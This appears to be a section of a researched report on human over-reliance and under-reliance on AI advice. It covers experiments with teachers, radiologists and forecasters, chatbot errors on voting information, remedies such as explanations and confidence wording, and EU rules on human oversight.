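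Much of the unfairness had nothing to do with AI, since teachers left an average gap of 1.38 even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. They may have stayed too close to the suggested mark whoever gave it, or they may have disagreed with the researchers about what the work deserved. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise without a suggestion, and such a group would have helped to separate these explanations.

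For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference. The estimate is imprecise, and its range includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions. Teachers treated the AI and the colleague alike in the lenient version, but their final marks were further from fair than in the harsh one, so news reports that they corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" can mislead.

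### What the teachers said about AI

The teachers who deferred to the AI rated it well below a human colleague on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average belief that it could grade fairly was 0.03. Many worried that it would overlook a student's illness, learning difficulties or home life. Yet 48 percent used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons.

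In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Rigissa Megalokonomou said of the teachers, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." They relied on AI without trusting it, like the patient who doubts the software but goes home anyway. A school that surveyed its teachers and found them sceptical of AI could therefore wrongly conclude that they would catch its mistakes.

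Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports Megalokonomou's explanation that people read strictness as competence. The paper supports this with a statistical analysis in which perceived ability accounts for about 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the explanation doesn't quite fit the paper's other results, and it is still unclear why the label mattered. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even in the harsh version, though by a smaller margin than in the lenient one. If they defer to graders who seem able, they should have deferred less to the AI than to the colleague. They also gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done.

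Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The AI label had a significant effect within each of these groups and not among other teachers. But the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about them.

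The checklist matters most for interpreting the experiment, because with it teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers. The experiment therefore shows people deferring to a machine when the evidence against it was in front of them. In real grading, with no checklist and thirty more scripts to mark, teachers might rely on the AI more, or they might fall back on their own judgement. The marks also had no effect on any student, and the median teacher spent about seven minutes on the whole survey.

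### Why fluent answers hide mistakes

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no checklist. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people less likely to think of an alternative, and that its persuasive form can hide uncertainty. Readers also lose some familiar warning signs. When people write about something they don't understand, their writing is often vague, clumsy or contradictory, but a language model can write false sentences as smoothly as true ones.

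Chatbots' answers about voting show that mistakes may be hard to notice. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested these answers for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It judged that 12 percent of answers to general questions in English could meaningfully mislead voters, half because they were inaccurate and half because they were out of date. Another 16 percent were incomplete or unclear. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late.

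A voter who doesn't already know the right date can't tell that "November 4" is wrong. An outdated answer is even harder to catch, because it was once correct and an old web page may confirm it. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, postal voting and polling places vary by state and locality and change with each election. A voter could therefore miss a deadline because of an answer that is right for another state or the previous year.

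Error rates depend heavily on the questions and the scoring. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The test included questions about topics other than how to vote, and an answer can contain an error without causing anyone to lose their vote.

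Voters could catch most of these mistakes by checking their state's official election website. But fewer than half of the nearly 1,000 AI answers that the States United Democracy Center examined from late 2025 and early 2026 directed voters there. A voter who gets a complete-sounding answer with no link has little reason to keep looking.

These tests found that chatbots give wrong answers fairly often, but did not measure how many voters would have spotted the mistakes or acted on them. The claim that fluency hides errors is plausible, and it fits the Melbourne survey's finding that most employees who used AI had relied on its output without checking it. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in fluent and in clumsy prose and compare how many checked each version.

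### Punishing some mistakes and accepting others

People may abandon machines too quickly (algorithm aversion) when they notice mistakes, and follow them too readily (automation bias) when they don't. This could explain why two seemingly opposite tendencies both occur. In Dietvorst's experiments, participants saw the true result beside each of the model's forecasts, so they could spot every error. A voter who asks a chatbot about postal ballots isn't shown the correct answer, so they may not notice a mistake.

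Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about voting and 12 of the answers are misleading. A user who spots only three of them will think it is right 97 percent of the time, when the true figure is 88 percent. A user who spots none will think it is perfect, check it less and become even less likely to spot the next mistake. Both users trust it too much, but either may stop using it, even for questions it answers well, after noticing that it gave the wrong date for Election Day.

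Consistent with this account, Müller-Trede and colleagues found that blatant mistakes put people off an adviser more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. Research on complacency explains why so many mistakes go unnoticed. The students in Dzindolet's research showed both tendencies, refusing to hand a task to a computer but letting its suggestions mislead them.

The Greek teachers and the evacuees fit less well. The teachers had evidence of a mistake in front of them, and the evacuees had watched the robot get lost a few minutes earlier, but this was not enough to make them reject the machine.

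Whether people reject a machine's advice may also depend on what they have to do to reject it. Dietvorst's participants chose in advance between two forecasters, and either choice took the same effort. To reject the machine, the teachers had to overturn a mark already on the page, and the evacuees had to ignore the only guidance available and find their own way through smoke. People may reject a machine more readily when they are choosing an adviser than when it has already given an answer. But this explanation is also incomplete, because some radiologists give an AI's reading too little weight even when it is in front of them.

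No experiment described here tests both halves of the account. In a fuller version of Müller-Trede's experiment, researchers would also record how many of the mistakes people accepted and ask them which ones they had noticed.

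## Ways to bring trust in line with performance

Raising trust helps people who reject good machines but harms those who already accept too many mistakes. The doctor in the earlier example follows 72 of the software's 80 correct readings and 12 of its 20 wrong ones. The table shows what might happen if the doctor's hospital praised the software, warned doctors about its mistakes, or marked the readings most likely to be wrong.

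| What the hospital does | Right readings followed (of 80) | Wrong readings followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| Praises the software | 76 | 16 | 80 |
| Warns about mistakes | 68 | 8 | 80 |
| Marks doubtful readings | 76 | 8 | 88 |

Praising the software cuts under-reliance from 10 to 5 percent but raises over-reliance from 60 to 80 percent. A survey would show that the doctors trusted the software more, and the hospital might call this a success even though the doctors made no more correct decisions. The warning raises under-reliance and lowers over-reliance, and it also leaves accuracy unchanged. Of the three approaches, only marking the doubtful readings improves calibration, because it changes trust by different amounts in different cases.

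Most remedies for algorithm aversion try to make people more willing to use a machine. Examples include presenting it as the usual method, adding a human reviewer, and showing that it learns from its mistakes, an approach Reich and colleagues tested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the machine is.

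### Letting people adjust a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected that people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could step in when they thought it was wrong. For *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they asked 288 people to predict how real American students had scored on a maths test, and paid a bonus for accurate predictions. They told participants that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

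When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did.

Another experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
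|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

Almost as many people used the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though 2 percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount. Every group that could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than the group that could not, mainly because more of its members used the model.

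In a third experiment, people who had adjusted the model's forecasts in one round were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round, even after learning how well they had done. People also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could change them, so the wish for control isn't specific to machines.

Giving people some control over a model's forecasts reduces under-reliance on a good model. The researchers did not test a bad model, and a little control might make people just as willing to use one. People who can adjust a forecast by only 2 percentiles also can't correct an error of 40 percentiles.

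### Explanations and the effort of checking

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice when an AI was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an influential test of this idea, used a long-outdated language model. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In earlier studies the AI had been much better than its users, so they had few chances to improve on its answers.

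Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the AI's judgement of a review or gave a short argument for its answer to a logic question. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

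For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Like the hospital's praise, the explanations made all of the advice more persuasive. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

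The researchers also tried showing people arguments for both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final decisions were no more accurate, since doubting an answer doesn't tell someone which answer is right.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make it easy to check the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations had this effect only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) presents this as a trade-off in which people check advice when doing so seems easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving the puzzle. A paragraph arguing that a beer review is positive saves little work, because the reader still has to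 read the review to check the argument.

On this account, explanations should help doctors more with false alarms than with missed tumours, which are harder to check for.

### Explaining a court ruling

Explanations may also make people accept a decision without helping them judge whether it is correct. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Some participants read how the AI worked in general, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation.

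On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the specific one, so people still leaned slightly towards appealing even when they got an explanation.

A general explanation of how the AI works can't reveal a mistake in a particular case, but it reduced the intention to appeal nearly as much as the specific explanation did. This suggests that people were responding largely to the court's willingness to explain itself. The researchers' analysis supports this interpretation, because feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust.

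Treating people with respect is a good reason for a court to explain its rulings. But *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* points out that challenges from the people involved also help to correct errors. If an explanation discourages appeals against right and wrong rulings equally, more of the wrong ones will stand. An explanation that improved calibration would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage them against mistaken ones, for instance by showing that the AI had relied on the wrong date. The press release doesn't specify whether the imagined ruling was correct, so we can't tell from the reported results whether calibration improved or trust simply rose overall.

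### Saying how sure the machine is

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these are a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the words it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence with that of 301 participants, who read its explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

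The researchers measured two things. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (share of answers at that level) × (difference between average confidence and share correct, ignoring the sign)

Suppose someone answers 100 questions. They are 90 percent confident in 60 of their answers and get 60 percent of those right. They are 50 percent confident in the other 40 and get half of those right. Their calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0, or 18 percentage points.

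Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. If a program is right 80 percent of the time and someone is 80 percent confident in every answer, that person has no calibration error but can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

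| Model | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by people reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers described the problem to his university, UC Irvine (2025), as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

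In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so a chatbot's long explanations can lead people to trust it more than they should.

The researchers then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and found that calibration and discrimination both improved. This only simulated a system that always matches its wording to its confidence, because no participant used one. Wrong wording would have the opposite effect, since "I am sure" before a mistake encourages over-reliance and "I am not sure" before a right answer encourages under-reliance.

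Better calibration did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Participants could not ask an expert or look the answer up, as a patient often can, so a warning that an answer was doubtful was less useful to them.

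### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who form an opinion before seeing an AI's advice can compare the two. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants chose which ingredient to replace in photographed meals to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with its confidence level.

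Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, so the results below combine them.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
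| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The new designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72 to 67 percent. This estimate is rough and the fall may be due to chance, but it suggests that as people caught more of the AI's mistakes, they also rejected more of its good advice.

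Participants also rated the system as more complex with these designs (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), though they did not find the task more difficult. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design based on customers' preferences could therefore pick the one with which they perform worst when the AI is wrong.

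These designs don't work everywhere. According to *AI Watchdog*, three similar designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding before seeing the machine's answer can even do harm if the machine is much better than the person. In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, one group saw the model's forecast before making each of their own and could use it as they liked. Another group had to either accept the model's forecasts or reject them, and made their own without seeing the model's. The first group's forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for the second, and were more accurate. Seeing the machine's answer first can mislead people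 when that answer is wrong, but it helps those who would otherwise start from a worse one.

### Warnings and apologies

The simplest remedy is to tell people to be careful, but this did little to reduce over-reliance in one experiment. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort images with advice from a simulated AI. Some received neutral instructions, and others were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. The sceptical group accepted 44 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 46 percent in the neutral group, and rejected 15 percent of the right advice, compared with 14 percent. A finer analysis found at most a slight fall in over-reliance and a rise in under-reliance. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a warning did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout.

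But a constant warning isn't always enough. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip, with optional advice from GPT-4 from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step. The screen displayed a warning that AI can make mistakes and a suggestion to check important information. Those who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the gap. Because everyone saw the warning, it may have helped a little, but it didn't make people check thoroughly. In a second study, which randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, receiving it increased their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

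After a mistake, a machine can also apologise or promise to do better. Any trust this restores is warranted only if the machine's performance has improved. In De Visser's experiments, the advisers tried to repair trust while their advice was getting worse.

People may start relying on a machine again once it works, even without an apology from it. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, the advice got worse for a while and then recovered. People's accuracy fell with it and then returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they used the advice much as before. It is less clear how their stated trust changed, because the paper's abstract reports that it rose after the advice got worse, while the discussion reports that it fell.

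### Choosing a remedy

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions made people more favourable to the algorithm by 0.23 standard deviations, which means that someone who received one would be more favourable than someone who did not about 56 percent of the time. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 65 percent.

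The meta-analysis measured whether aversion fell, but not whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong. One approach it recommends testing further is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. That might persuade someone to use a good algorithm, but it does not help them when the algorithm fails, and a bad algorithm can be popular too.

The experiments show which kind of mistake each remedy affects, but not which remedy is strongest, because they used different tasks and measures.

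| Remedy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Small adjustments to forecasts | Not measured | Fell: share choosing a good model rose from 47% to about 70% |
| Explanations of the AI's answer | Rose on two tasks, fell on one | Fell on the two tasks where over-reliance rose |
| Explanations that make checking easy | Fell | Not reported |
| Wording that matches the model's confidence | Not measured directly, but people distinguished right from wrong answers better | Not measured directly |
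| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | Fell from 64% to 48% | Probably rose slightly |
| Instruction to stay sceptical | Little change (46% to 44%) | Little change (14% to 15%) |

A hospital should therefore find out whether its doctors trust the software too little or too much before it chooses a remedy. If they ignore software that performs better than they do, letting them adjust its output may help. If they accept its errors, the hospital could require them to make their own decision before they see the output, though this takes more time and may lead them to reject some good advice.

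*To Trust or to Think* suggests using such designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For example, if a skin-diagnosis program always fails on tattooed skin, a clinic could ask for the trainee's own diagnosis first in those cases and show the program's answer immediately in all others. This would take little extra effort, but the clinic would have to know in advance where the program fails.

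## Whether human overseers catch a machine's mistakes

A clinic that can't predict where its program will fail may ask a person to catch the failures as they happen. This is human oversight, in which a person can monitor, correct or stop a machine's decisions. Oversight only helps if overseers correct more mistakes than they introduce by overruling the machine when it is right.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

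Some overseers approve each decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor who signs off on every reading a program makes. Others let the machine act and step in when something looks wrong, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car. Others review a decision only after someone appeals, such as a bank employee who reconsiders a loan application that software rejected.

Different kinds of human oversight let different mistakes through. Someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day may start approving them out of habit, and someone who monitors a machine has to stay alert for long periods when nothing happens. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The case appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions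 handle personal data.

People who review appeals see only the mistakes that someone noticed and objected to. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan has a reason to complain, but a patient whose illness the software misses doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

If an organisation makes too many decisions to check them all, it can have people review a sample. This may reveal a pattern, such as a program often failing on one group of patients. But as the EDPS points out, the harm may already have happened by then, and mistakes outside the sample may go unnoticed.

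*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist could correct a single report, a system designer could watch for a gradual decline in accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer could order the developer to retrain the program. The radiologist alone is unlikely to notice accuracy fall by one percentage point, and the designer, who looks for trends, can't catch an error in time to help the current patient.

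### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
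- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, for example with a button

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

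None of these duties apply yet. A 2026 amendment, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes systems for hiring, education, credit and policing, which were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026.

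Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic program in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or other significant effects, according to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has expressly agreed. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, people can at least give their point of view, contest the decision and ask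 for a human to intervene, according to the regulation's *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*.

The word "solely" could leave a large gap, because an organisation might avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EDPS notes that some researchers call this "quasi-automation". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap by ruling that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

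Neither article sets a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but Gaube and colleagues note that regulators would find it hard to test whether a particular arrangement is effective. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since Peters and Scharlau's instruction to stay sceptical made little difference.

### When the doctor and the program disagree

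Suppose a program gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a scan shows a tumour and is right 90 percent of the time, while the doctor who oversees it would be right 80 percent of the time alone. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong about the scans the program gets wrong. Of 100 scans, both will be right about 72 (0.9 × 0.8), only the program about 18 (0.9 × 0.2), only the doctor about 8 (0.1 × 0.8), and neither about 2 (0.1 × 0.2).

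The doctor and the program disagree about 26 of the 100 scans, and the program is right about 18 of those, or 69 percent. If the doctor always keeps their own answer, 80 of the final decisions will be right, compared with 90 if the doctor always accepts the program's. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree will get 85 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone.

To improve on the program, the doctor has to overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A doctor who correctly overrules it 6 times and wrongly overrules it 4 times raises the number of right decisions from 90 to 92 out of 100. Settling disagreements cannot raise it above 98, because in the other two cases the doctor and the program make the same mistake and nothing alerts the doctor to it.

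The doctor therefore needs to know when their own judgement is better than the program's. Suppose half of the scans are clear to the doctor, who gets 95 percent of them right, and the other half are murky, and the doctor gets 65 percent of those right. The doctor's average is still 80 percent. If the program is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds, the doctor should overrule it on clear scans and follow it on murky ones. This gives 92.5 percent accuracy (half of 95 plus half of 90), even though the doctor is less accurate than the program overall. In general, when errors are independent and all mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should overrule the program only if, before the disagreement was known, the doctor's answer was more likely to be right than the program's.

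In practice, the doctor and the program often make mistakes on the same scans, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. The next table keeps their accuracies the same but assumes that both are wrong about the same 8 scans instead of 2.

| Of 100 scans | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the program right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 2 |
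| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Program right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Most decisions the doctor could get right | 98 | 92 |

When the overseer's errors overlap with the program's, even perfect judgement about when to overrule the program would add only 2 correct decisions. An overseer who makes different mistakes from the program may be more useful than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes.

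The rate at which overseers accept a machine's output is little evidence of whether they are doing their job. Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to judge how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers accepted its recommendation 95 percent of the time. The officers may have approved recommendations automatically, or overruled the system in exactly the right cases. If the doctor with independent errors overruled the program on 5 scans in 100, accuracy could be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent, depending on which 5.

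### Why adding a person can make results worse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for such oversight.

1. Governments allow agencies to use algorithms that may be wrong or unfair, on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.
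3. So the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without making them safe.
4. They also let agencies and developers blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to do worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved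 creating something, such as text.

This pattern matches the arithmetic in the example of the doctor and the program. People are usually right to overrule an AI that is worse than they are, but when the AI is better, most disagreements are the person's mistake, so they need to be much more selective about overruling it. The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the harder situation, where the AI is better, has probably become more common.

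These results don't fully establish Green's second step, because requiring a person and an AI together to outperform each of them alone is a demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues call this "synergy", and distinguish it from catching errors and from taking over when a machine reaches its limits. A safety driver who brakes too often makes the average journey worse, but may be worth having for the one time the car fails to detect a pedestrian. Most experiments measure average accuracy, which gives little weight to such rare failures.

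### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers always showed them the X-ray and varied whether they also showed them an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

The AI was CheXpert, a program from 2019 that estimates the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

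When radiologists saw CheXpert's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18 percent. But the radiologists became no more accurate on average and took about 4 percent longer. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, reduced their average error by 4 percent. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably wasn't the problem.

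Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions improved radiologists' assessments when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, but worsened them when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain without the AI, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors in how radiologists combined the predictions with their own judgement. To measure the first, they used odds, which compare the chance that a patient has a condition with the chance that the patient doesn't. Taking the logarithm of the odds lets separate pieces of evidence add up:

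new log-odds = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

If the AI's evidence is entirely new, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of a collapsed lung, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by 8. The odds should become 2 to 1, or a 67 percent chance. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises to only about 34 percent.

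Giving good evidence too little weight can't by itself explain why accuracy failed to rise. A radiologist who made only this error would still adjust their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough, so the predictions should have helped at least a little.

The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition is present in 10 percent of patients, and the AI gives a 30 percent probability because of a faint shadow. The radiologist has already seen the shadow and has good reason to think it harmless. The prediction adds almost nothing, but the radiologist takes it as a warning, raises their estimate and becomes less accurate.

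The researchers used this explanation to sort the readings by whether the predictions should have helped, then compared that with how the radiologists' average error changed. Error is the distance between the probability a radiologist reported and the correct answer (0 or 1), and it averaged 0.22 across the whole experiment.

| What the AI's prediction should do if radiologists ignore the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in average error |
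|---|---|---|
| Help | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Help or harm | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Harm | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their share of the readings, these changes add up to almost zero because smaller losses in three quarters of the readings offset large benefits in the other quarter.

Underweighting and automation bias can occur together. A doctor who moves only a quarter of the way towards an AI's answers gains too little from the right ones and still becomes less accurate after the wrong ones. As evidence of automation bias, the EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists became significantly less accurate at reading mammograms when an AI's suggestions were wrong.

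Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, which is the usual way of combining the two. For one condition, if missing a diagnosis was considered serious enough, the best policy involved a radiologist in 51 percent of cases, most of them without the AI's help. Radiologists did better than the AI, CheXpert, when its predictions were uncertain.

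The division between people and AI would probably be different with a newer program. CheXpert was at a disadvantage because the specialists who set the standard also saw the clinical history. The radiologists were using the AI as an aid, and might have been more critical of it if they had been looking specifically for its mistakes.

### When call screeners rejected wrong scores

Workers who screen calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a program gave them wrong information. They decide which reports to investigate, using the program's risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the scores it should have shown in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

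The screeners were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the program, so they were not ignoring it. The evidence is unusually realistic because the screeners were doing their ordinary jobs and nobody had planted the mistakes.

The screeners knew things that the score did not reflect, including what the caller had told them, so they could easily doubt a score that was far too low for a frightening call. Radiologists who look at the same image as an AI have less chance of noticing such a conflict. The study shows that the screeners did not simply follow the score. It can't show how many children their decisions protected, because a corrected score is only the risk estimate the program was meant to produce, not proof of whether a child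 was safe.

Having their own information doesn't guarantee that people will oversee an AI well either. The Greek teachers had a checklist that contradicted the AI's harsh mark, but they left much of that harshness uncorrected.

### What overseers need

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues split the second condition into three parts. A warning sign has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and understand what it means. For example, a program's log may record that an image came from an unfamiliar scanner, but this won't help a doctor who never opens the log.

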